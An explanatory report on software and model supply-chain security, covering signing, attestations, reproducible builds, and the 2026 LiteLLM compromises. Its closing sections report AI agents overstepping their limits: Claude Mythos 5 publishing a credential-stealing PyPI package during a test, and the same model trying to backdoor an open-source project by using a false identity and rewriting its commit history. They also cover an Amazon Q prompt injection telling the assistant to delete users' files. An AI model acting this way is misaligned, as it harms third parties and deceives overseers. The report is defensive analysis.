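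Python's standard installer, pip, and its popular rival uv can read a file that lists the exact packages to install and the expected publisher of each. But neither checks the publisher before installing, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. For now, users have to notice a change of publisher themselves or run a separate tool.

### Building the file again

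A reproducible build lets users check a published file without trusting the platform that built it. Someone else compiles the same source in the same environment and compares the hashes. If they match, nobody tampered with the published file between source and download, unless the same attacker also tampered with the second build. Diverse double-compiling is still necessary if both builds use a corrupted compiler.

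Over 96% of packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can be reproduced in continuous tests, according to figures cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). Debian builds packages on its own machines and records how it built them, whereas PyPI receives finished files from maintainers, who may not have recorded the exact source version or tools they used.

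Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from the four registries using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if the code was the same, even if timestamps or descriptive fields differed. For PyPI packages without attestations, 49.1% of attempts got as far as a comparison and 64.6% of those matched, so about 32% of all attempts in this group produced a match. The sample already excluded packages with no link to public source code.

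Many of the mismatches had innocent causes. For example, the original build of the package tidesurf used Cython 3.2.3, while the rebuild used Cython 3.2.6, which generated different code. Packages with compiled components matched far less often than those in pure Python, and many of the numerical libraries that AI systems use are compiled. A mismatch on PyPI is therefore only weak evidence of an attack, although a match is strong evidence against tampering.

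Build records help only slightly with this. Solarin and colleagues could verify a share of PyPI packages about 40 percentage points higher among projects with attestations than among those without, even when they ignored the attestations and guessed the source version. Reading the version from the attestation added another 3.6 points, so most of the advantage apparently came from how those projects build their software. Some records also identify the wrong source, because a release workflow edited the code after the recorded version.

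### Lists of components

A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a piece of software, much like the ingredient label on food, a comparison SLSA makes. When a malicious version becomes known, an operator can use the list to find which systems contain it without searching every machine, though the list does not block the attack itself. The list must be complete and describe the file actually in use, so a signed build record is a useful companion to it.

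CycloneDX, a format for such lists, has a machine-learning variant that covers models. Compressed copies of a model often share the original's name, so each entry should include the file's hash.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, a configuration and a *tokenizer*, which divides text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing these files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a *manifest* that lists every file in the model with its hash. One signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the model. The signer can use an ordinary long-lived key, a company certificate or Sigstore.

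To check the model, a program verifies the signature on the manifest and confirms that it belongs to the expected publisher. With Sigstore, it also checks the certificate and the log entry, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. It then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the manifest. Changing a single weight, or replacing the tokenizer with one from another version, makes the check fail. If an adapter has its own signature, that signature and the base model's can both be valid even when the adapter and base model do not belong together.

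The check should run before any program loads the files, because some model formats can execute code during loading. It should also cover the same copy the server will use. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers sign models, but operators still have to set up the check on the download path by hand.

Many publishers sign only the weights or the packaged software, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). This leaves the templates that turn a user's request into the model's input open to tampering. The attack in that paper uses this gap, and it fails if the publisher signs the complete release and the operator verifies all of it when the model runs.

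NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalogue under the OpenSSF standard. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that makes signing part of publishing a model. No published count of signed models across the main sharing sites appears to exist, so it is hard to say how common signing is beyond a few large producers.

### Rebuilding a model

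Many users run a compressed copy of a model downloaded from a third party, and the original publisher's signature does not cover that copy. The third party can sign it, but this shows only who made it. Someone has to repeat the compression to confirm that the copy is faithful.

Liu and Tsai write the process as

$$Q = \mathcal{T}(W, \theta, C, M;\, E)$$

Here $Q$ is the compressed file and $W$ the original weights. The recipe $\theta$ sets the precision of each part, and $C$ is the calibration data used to identify which weights matter most. $M$ covers the tokenizer and other accompanying material, and $E$ is the environment, including the compiler and processor. A survey covered the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded the full environment, so nobody could rebuild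 any of them from recorded inputs alone. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148.

It is possible to reproduce the files. Liu and Tsai tested eight compressed files, two from each of four repositories, and at first could reproduce only one from the published description. When they supplied the exact recipe and a compiler setting, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one common type of processor. The compiler setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates $a \times b + c$. With rounding done twice, the two platforms they tested produced identical files with no measurable loss of quality.

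The calibration data was harder to reproduce. Recalculating it from the same text gave values that differed by a median of about 0.005%, enough to change 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore need to supply the exact calibration file and its hash.

Training has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Computers round the result of each step, so the order of operations matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic,

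$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1$$

because the 1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum. A graphics processor performs many additions in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences accumulate over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus add that software frameworks may also choose different internal methods for the same calculation.

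Engineers can often force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat. To repeat the run, the checker then needs the same hardware and software, the complete training data and enough computing power. This may be realistic for a small adapter, but hardly anyone outside the supplier could do it for a large model.

A checker might instead accept weights that are close enough. Liu and Tsai tested this idea on compressed files. Their statistics could distinguish widespread random tampering above a certain size from ordinary rounding differences, but did not detect a targeted edit to the table that converts tokens into numbers. Even without tampering, training runs can differ by much more than compressions do, so a tolerance wide enough for training runs would leave an attacker more room to make undetected changes.

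Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to verify the steps that give the same result every time, such as preparing the data or compressing the finished model. Training would need other evidence, such as a signed statement from secure hardware about which program ran. Such evidence does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. The compression results suggest that even the repeatable steps need better records than most publishers keep.

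### One forged update, followed through

Suppose an attacker prepares an update to a popular package, labels it an urgent security fix and includes code that steals passwords. The genuine project signs its releases, publishes build records and makes its builds reproducible. Whether these safeguards stop the update depends on what the attacker has stolen.

An attacker who steals only a registry token can upload a malicious file but cannot sign it as the project or run the project's pipeline. Any user who requires the project's signature or build record will reject the file, and an independent rebuild will not match it. The file will still reach users whose installers check none of this. A project that publishes only through Trusted Publishing has no long-lived token to steal.

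The package manager pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry, has an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro applied this rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents involving stolen credentials, and it flagged 17. The other 24 belonged to packages, including LiteLLM, that had no earlier evidence to compare.

The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule with the access they had. In most cases an attestation from their own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks that evidence exists but not whose it is. Users would do better to require evidence from the project's repository.

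The rule also blocks genuine patches. With it switched on, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install. Fourteen of them failed because of one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version. A project that wants users to enforce such checks has to send every patch through its pipeline, including urgent patches and those for old versions.

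If an attacker steals a signing key and can also deliver the file, for example by controlling a download server, the malicious update will pass an ordinary signature check. TUF still blocks it if the project requires two signatures and the attacker has only one key. A required build record also blocks it, unless the stolen key belongs to the build platform. A rebuild from source won't match the malicious file. With Sigstore there is no permanent signing key to steal, so the attacker has to take over the identity of a developer or pipeline.

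A forged model is harder to detect than a forged software package. Outsiders can check a package independently by rebuilding it, but they usually cannot repeat a model's training. A required training record could still expose the forgery.

If an attacker adds malicious code to the source repository and the release pipeline runs as usual, the signature is valid, the build record is accurate, and a rebuild matches the release because the malicious code is in the source. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted pipelines, and pnpm's rule flagged none of them.

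A required second reviewer may stop an attacker who controls only one developer's account. Holders of offline TUF keys may also refuse to sign a malicious release, but only if they examine it. If the attacker controls the build machine and leaves the source clean, as at SolarWinds, a rebuild from that source exposes the difference. Otherwise someone has to find the malicious code by reading it or by testing what it does.

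The table assumes that the project uses each safeguard and that the user's software enforces it.

| Safeguard | Stolen registry token | Stolen signing key | Control of source and pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of an approved file | Blocks a swapped file; cannot judge a new version | Same | Same |
| PyPI's 14-day rule | Blocks additions to older releases only | Same, if the attacker uploads to PyPI | Same |
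| Ordinary signature | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
| TUF with several offline keys | Blocks | Blocks if the attacker has too few keys | Passes if the key holders approve the release |
| Sigstore with an expected identity | Blocks | No permanent key to steal | Passes, but leaves a public log entry |
| Trusted Publishing only | No long-lived token to steal | Blocks upload by the key alone | Passes |
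| SLSA provenance, level 3 | Blocks | Blocks unless the key is the build platform's | Passes if the malicious code is in the source |
| Independent rebuild | Mismatch | Mismatch | Matches if the malicious code is in the source; mismatch if only the build is corrupt |
| Independent retraining of a model | Usually impractical | Usually impractical | Usually impractical |
| Bill of materials | Does not block; helps find affected systems | Same | Same |

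## LiteLLM: one project compromised twice in 2026

In March 2026, someone with a stolen PyPI token uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The project rebuilt its release pipeline with several of the safeguards described above, including Trusted Publishing and signatures. In October, an attacker took over the new pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish a third malicious version.

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models through a single interface. A company can also run it as a *proxy*, a server that receives all the company's requests and forwards each one to the right provider. The proxy stores the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in its database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, points out that one breached server therefore exposes all of them. *Three’s a Crowd* (2026), by the cloud security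 company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments.

### March: a malicious update to a security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. According to Wiz, a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy and several developer tools from Checkmarx, another security company, before it reached LiteLLM. LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to scan its code but did not pin the version, so it automatically installed a malicious release of the scanner.

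*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries for LiteLLM's *container images*, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The scanner did not need these credentials, but its malicious version could read them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the stolen token to Trivy, and adds that attackers used the same method to publish malicious versions of another popular package, telnyx.

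The token let the attackers upload releases without needing LiteLLM's pipeline or source code. They uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. Attackers can use some stolen keys to publish other packages, and PyPI describes a cycle in which each theft supplies the credentials for the next attack.

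Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

### A file that runs whenever Python starts

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in a proxy server file, so it ran only on machines that loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and a startup file.

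Each time Python starts, it reads certain files in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files normally tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also executes some of the instructions in them. The malware was in one of these files, so it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. It also reached machines where an agent framework or another AI tool had installed LiteLLM as a dependency.

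The startup file also exposed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that a bug made the malware launch new processes endlessly until the machine crashed. Startup files are prone to this mistake because if one launches a second Python program, that program reads the same file and launches a third. Engineers noticed the crashes and looked for the cause. Without the bug, the theft might have continued for longer.

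### How long the March files were available

LiteLLM says the two versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but PyPI puts the total at 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the files about 1 hour 12 minutes later. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says the files were available for at least two hours.

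LiteLLM separately warns everyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. This window is more than five hours long because it runs to 16:00, by which time the team and PyPI had deleted the files. The figures of 40 minutes and two and a half hours do conflict, and neither LiteLLM nor PyPI explains why. PyPI is probably right, since it runs the registry and gives a time for each stage.

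The download counts differ too. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* gives 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over its longer period. PyPI used its figure to estimate how many installations take the newest version automatically. Its count works out at about 780 downloads a minute, and LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute:

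$$\frac{119{,}000 / 152}{1{,}700} \approx 46\%$$

PyPI puts the share at 40% to 50%. These users depended entirely on someone else noticing the malware first. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because one build server can install the same package many times a day.

The malware did not reach users who had pinned an earlier version. It also did not reach users of LiteLLM's official container image, because LiteLLM pins the packages that go into the image.

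### The rebuilt pipeline

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases for a week. The team replaced its credentials and hired Mandiant, a Google company that investigates security breaches, and a smaller firm called Veria Labs. The team also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the project's source code and found that all of them matched.

The first release from the new pipeline was version 1.83.0. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

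- Tests and security scans run in isolated environments, where a malicious scanner should find no publishing credentials.
- A separate repository handles releases, which makes the release credentials harder to reach.
- The pipeline publishes to PyPI through Trusted Publishing.
- Nobody can replace the image behind a Docker release tag, such as a version number, after publication.
- The pipeline signs container images.

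The team also began pinning its build tools and planned to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages. Attackers who repeated the March Trivy attack would have found much less to steal. But the new pipeline ran on GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code, and most of its protections depended on no attacker gaining control of the project's GitHub organisation.

### October: from a leaked key to a signed release

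*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second compromise to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository without realising that it contained a master key. The team soon noticed, removed the file from the repository's history, and marked the exposed keys for revocation. But it never revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied the key could still use it.

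The key gave access to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. The agents needed only a GitHub token that could propose changes, but the team had given them one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the owner's token. Two-factor authentication did not help because GitHub issues this type of token after the user logs in, and does not ask for the second factor again when someone uses the token for sensitive changes.

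The attacker now had full control of every LiteLLM repository and used it to run automated jobs that collected any passwords and tokens they could access. These included the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. The attacker also entered other internal systems, mainly looking for keys to AI providers.

The attacker next targeted the release repository, proposing a change that would make the pipeline fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. The attacker could not get the approval needed to merge it, so they used the owner's token to turn off that requirement and made the change.

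Normally, a release also needs an authorised engineer to start it and a special account to approve it. That account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed these requirements to publish more often and deliver bug fixes to users of older versions. After that, any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

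Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office-device rule anyway. They think the attacker chose to use two identities instead because changing the rule would have left more noticeable log entries.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, and the container images followed at 11:46. LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00. PyPI's first report in March had come about as long after the upload. The PyPI files were no longer available by 13:23, but the images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people who could remove them.

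Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, adds that several general labels, including "latest", pointed to the malicious images during this time. Unlike release tags, these labels are supposed to move to each new version, so an operator who requested "latest" could have received the malware without choosing version 1.107.0.

### What the October version did

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that this malware also ran every time Python started. It stole much the same kinds of credentials as the March malware, plus browser passwords and the provider keys in a proxy's database. It also installed a backdoor, a background program that once an hour looked up a server's address, repeated the theft, and ran whatever code the server supplied.

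Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. That is roughly 470 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The lower rate may mean that more users had pinned their versions, but Wiz and PyPI may count downloads differently, and the normal rate could also have changed by October. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and nobody had publicly identified the attacker.

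The evidence for most of this chain of events comes from LiteLLM's own investigation. The team first believed that the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. Jensen and Wang later replaced this explanation with the leaked master key.

Singh's analysis of the published files independently supports part of that account. Apart from the malware, the source package for version 1.107.0 differed in only five files from the public code at 08:50 UTC that morning, less than three hours before the release. Four had a harmless edit that genuine LiteLLM releases also contain. The fifth had one extra line in the build settings, which told the build program to copy another folder into the finished package.

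The malware was in that folder, which was not in any version of LiteLLM's public source. The attacker had also left the folder out of the source package, so someone who read only that package would have seen one odd line and no malicious code. A pipeline would produce this result if it took its source from a slightly altered private copy.

### Which safeguards failed

Several safeguards were missing in March and present in October. The attacker got past them by acting as the people who administered them.

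| Safeguard | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned build tools | Absent for Trivy | Not on the attacker's route |
| Isolated stages and a separate release repository | Absent | Bypassed with the owner's token |
| Trusted Publishing | Absent | Bypassed: the attacker published through the real pipeline |
| Review of changes to the release repository | No separate repository yet | Stopped the first attempt, then bypassed with the owner's token |
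| Approval of each release by a second person | Bypassed by direct upload | Failed: the attacker held both identities |
| Approval from the office device | Bypassed, if it existed, by direct upload | Absent: the team had relaxed the rule |
| Revocation of exposed keys | Not on the attacker's route | Absent for the master key |
| Signed container images | Absent, but the attackers left the images alone | Failed: the pipeline signed the malicious images |
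| Users' own pins to an earlier version | Held | Held |

On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM said that the attacker had needed to compromise "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's account makes it doubtful that the controls were independent, because anyone with the owner's token could switch off the review of changes to the release repository and restore or remove the rules for approving a release. With control of the release, that person could then obtain a genuine signature.

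An independent control would have to be one the owner of the GitHub organisation could not change. For example, PyPI or the user's installer could require a second signature from a key that LiteLLM kept offline, as TUF allows. The office device was similar, but GitHub enforced the rule requiring it, and the owner could change that rule.

Users could also have found the malicious code in all three versions by comparing the packages with LiteLLM's public source code, which did not contain it. LiteLLM made the same comparison for its older releases after March. To make this check automatic, the project would have to publish every edit its pipeline makes, including the harmless ones Singh found, or the check would also flag genuine releases.

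The March hardening may have helped even though it didn't prevent the October attack. Nobody knows how many other attacks it prevented, because there is no unhardened LiteLLM to compare. It may also have made the October attack harder, since the attacker had to obtain several identities, failed to get a change approved, and resorted to a method that left more traces. But none of those traces led the team to stop the release.

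We can't infer from two incidents at one project how often such attacks succeed elsewhere. LiteLLM is an unusually attractive target because its users keep so many valuable keys in one place. Still, it is a well-documented AI case to set beside the npm packages whose own pipelines published malicious versions.

In both attacks, a tool had more access than it needed. In March, the Trivy scanner could read credentials for publishing software, and in October, an experimental agent platform held the credentials of the organisation's owner. Limiting each tool to the access its job requires would probably have stopped both attacks early, whereas pinning Trivy would have helped only in March.

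### Changes since October

LiteLLM immediately locked its public registries, removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. It later published a blog post, *What we are changing after October 21*, about why the earlier hardening had not prevented the attack and what the project would change.

The team also replaced the key that signed its container images. The old key had signed both genuine and malicious images, so LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust that key's signature only on images published before version 1.107.0. A program that checks the signature but not when the image was published would still accept a malicious image.

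Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed releases with short-lived certificates instead of a stored key, which makes signatures safer. But the October attacker used LiteLLM's own release repository, so a certificate would probably still have shown the expected identity.

LiteLLM has also changed how it delivers genuine security updates. A public patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI agents can help them exploit it before users have upgraded. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) therefore announced a separate registry, now in operation, that delivers fixes for the most severe flaws privately before their public release. The first of these fixes are due to come from a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which worked with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in open-source software.

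Users of the private registry get the most important patches before everyone else. The registry is also one more update channel that LiteLLM has to protect. A malicious update sent through it would reach fewer people, but fewer outsiders could inspect it. In March, 13 reports from users helped PyPI act sooner.

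## Other malicious updates compared

LiteLLM's attackers got in with stolen credentials. Other attackers have entered the update path through a build machine, a volunteer's project or an unclaimed package name. The entry point largely determines which safeguards could have stopped the attack.

### Two precedents from ordinary software

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2019, intruders whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company. That autumn they added harmless test code to an Orion release, apparently to see whether they could alter a build without anyone noticing.

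In February 2020 the attackers installed a program on SolarWinds' build machine. When an Orion build started, the program replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original when the build finished. Developers who read the source afterwards saw only the clean file. SolarWinds' own pipeline compiled and signed the result, and customers began to receive it in March.

The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a short trial on a test machine would not have detected it. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers went further into only a small share of those networks, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

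FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, exposed the attack in December 2020, more than eight months after the first malicious update. Its staff had noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. While investigating a break-in to their own network, they traced it to Orion.

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. One volunteer had maintained it for years. In 2021 a developer using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is.

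The malicious program was in the public repository, inside files that looked like test data. The instruction that extracted it during a build was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributors download and compile. Archives for projects of this kind normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so one more difference didn't stand out.

On affected machines, the backdoor interfered with the program that handles remote logins. Anyone with the attackers' private key could sign a command, send it and have it run with full control of the machine, while logins worked normally for everyone else. As with the black-box construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, nobody without the key could have triggered the backdoor by trial and error.

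Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the malicious code after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published the finding on 29 March 2024, 34 days after version 5.6.0 was released. By then, the malicious versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases.

A signature check would have accepted both the SolarWinds and XZ Utils updates. A rebuild from source would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, but only the company could have done one, because Orion's source code is private. Anyone could have rebuilt XZ Utils, but a rebuild from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. To find it, a checker would have had to start from the repository and investigate why the archive differed from it.

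### Malicious releases of AI packages

PyTorch is a widely used framework for building and training models. Besides its stable releases, it publishes a *nightly* version, which is built automatically from the latest code. In December 2022, the nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. The name was unregistered on PyPI until 25 December, when someone uploaded a malicious package under it. Installers that checked both places installed the attacker's copy.

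The malicious package collected passwords, login keys and files from the user's home folder when a program loaded it. PyTorch learned of it on 30 December, after five days and more than 2,300 downloads. The person behind it later claimed to be a security researcher who had already reported the problem, but testing the weakness did not require copying people's private keys. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name.

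PyTorch kept control of its accounts, code and build machines throughout this attack. The attacker needed only one weakness, which was that the software requested a dependency by name without ensuring that it came from the intended server. Users would have rejected the substitute if they had required each dependency to come from a specified publisher, or had checked the file against a recorded hash of the genuine one.

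The 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the computer-vision package, began inside the release pipeline. An attacker proposed a code change from a branch with commands hidden in its name. One of the project's automated jobs inserted that name into a command line and ran it, which let the attacker tamper with the shared cache that later builds used. The job ran as soon as the attacker submitted the proposal, so no reviewer had to accept it.

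The pipeline then published version 8.3.41 on 4 December with code that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A user compared the package on PyPI with the public code and reported that they differed. That version had been available for about 12 hours.

The maintainers released 8.3.42 to replace it, but they had not yet found how the attacker got in, so the same pipeline put the malware into the replacement too. For about an hour, users who installed the fix received a second malicious update. Of the known AI cases, this is about the closest to a malicious security patch sent in good faith, because the real maintainers released it through their official channel and intended it as a fix.

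Two more malicious versions followed on 7 December. The attacker uploaded them with the old PyPI token that the project had not revoked, so repairing the pipeline alone would not have prevented them. A check of the publisher's identity would have accepted the first pair, which came from the genuine pipeline, but rejected the second.

Malicious releases of AI software in 2026 also included PyTorch Lightning 2.6.3, mistralai 2.4.6 and packages from Mastra. PyTorch Lightning would be the most useful of the three to an attacker who wanted to tamper with a model before its release, because it organises model training and so runs on machines that hold training data and unfinished weights. The other two would be more useful for stealing credentials. The mistralai package needs a key to connect applications to the French company Mistral's models, and developers use Mastra to build agents, which often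 hold credentials for several other services.

Another case involved xinference, an open-source platform for running models. *xinference PyPI Compromise, What to Do If You Installed It* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarises research on the case by the security company JFrog. Versions 2.6.0, 2.6.1 and 2.6.2 contained malicious code in the file that Python reads whenever a program loads the package, so installing the package did not by itself run the code. Because all three versions were malicious, an organisation that went back one release from 2.6.2 would still have had the malicious code.

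JFrog linked the attack to TeamPCP, the group that Wiz blamed for the March attack on LiteLLM, because the malware had a similar structure and carried the group's marker. TeamPCP denied it and blamed a copycat. The marker is weak evidence on its own, since anyone who has read about earlier attacks can copy it. The similar structure is somewhat better evidence, but people can copy published malware too. Either way, as NewMaxx points out, anyone who ran the affected versions should treat the machine as compromised.

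### Updates to agent tools

A tool for an AI agent can be dangerous even if it contains no foreign program. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add text to the public code of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant that works inside a popular code editor. The text instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered code as version 1.84.0 and withdrew it about a week later, after security researchers reported the problem. According to Amazon, a formatting mistake had prevented the instructions from running.

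A malware scanner that looks for known harmful programs could easily fail to flag such a file, because the harmful part is a request in English that the assistant is able to carry out. The same text in the project's documentation would have been harmless, so a reviewer has to know which files an agent will read as instructions.

An attacker can also publish a harmless skill and add malicious code later. Zenity Labs, which researches the security of AI agents, found cloned skills that had changed in this way. When a user examines a clone, it can behave exactly like the skill it copies. The fake Postmark email tool was also harmless at first and gained malicious code later.

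A user who approves a skill at installation has usually approved only a name and a source. Even if the user reads every file of version 1 and correctly finds nothing wrong, that judgement covers only those files. If the agent's software later fetches version 2 from the same source and keeps the old permissions, version 2 runs under the approval given for version 1, without the user having reviewed the new files.

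Tying the approval to a hash of all the skill's files would close this gap, because the software would have to ask again after any change. Each request should show what changed, because a user who sees the same general question after every small correction will soon agree without looking. Requests for new access, such as permission to read email or contact another server, deserve more attention than a spelling correction. But rewording the instructions can do harm without any new permission, as it would have in Amazon Q, so someone still has to read the text.

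Even a hash covers only what is in the files. Some skills direct the agent to fetch further instructions from a website each time they run. The site's owner can change those instructions without changing any file on the user's machine. Approving such a skill therefore means trusting the site for as long as the skill is installed, unless the agent's software prevents it from fetching instructions.

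### A malicious package published during a test

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents published malicious packages while working on tasks from their developers or testers. No person had chosen to attack anyone. The best-documented case involves Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

Claude was taking part in a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find hidden text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the network. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left the machine connected, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

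Inside the practice network, Claude found a fictional company's guide that told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. If Claude registered the missing name on PyPI, the company's machines would presumably install whatever it uploaded. Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and at first it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that did not ask for a number. It opened the PyPI account and uploaded the malware.

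The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages and checks them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The company had nothing to do with the exercise, and Claude did not know it existed. Like the Trivy scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline, this scanner had access to credentials it did not need for its job.

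Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, identified the package as mlflow-ui, following a lead from a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents. MLflow is a widely used program for tracking machine-learning experiments, so the name would have looked plausible to an AI developer. Nobody had published a genuine mlflow-ui, so this was a new package rather than an update. As in the PyTorch case, the weakness was that software requested a name its owner had not registered on PyPI.

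Accounts differ on who stopped the package. Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems with removing it automatically, while the headline of a newspaper story by Hakan credits someone from Vienna. Both could be right if a person's report set off an automatic removal.

A more important question is how much of the blame belongs to the set-up and how much to the model. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It pointed out that the model had been told it had no internet access and that the model's usual filters against misuse were off.

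The model's written reasoning complicates that explanation. Early in the run, Claude noted that on the real internet this would be an actual attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for its secure connections, although they were genuine, and partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. When automated scanners began to install the package, Claude took them for part of the exercise too.

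By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its emphasis. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) still blames poor operational security, but adds motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, reports much the same conclusion from the company's later assessment. The revised account fits the evidence better because, although the open connection explains how the model could reach PyPI, a more careful model would have stopped when it recognised the possible consequences of publishing the package.

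Anthropic found the incident by searching its own records. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. The review found three incidents but missed some runs with internet access, and a fourth incident came to light in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Claude examined 9.2 million that an initial filter had selected, and the search found no other case of similar severity.

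### An agent that tried to plant a backdoor

Claude Mythos 5 came closer to the XZ Utils method in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the faulty connection from the PyPI case was not a factor.

Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get a backdoor into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When challenged, it used a second false identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the history of its code changes. Anthropic assessed the case in October. The company found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

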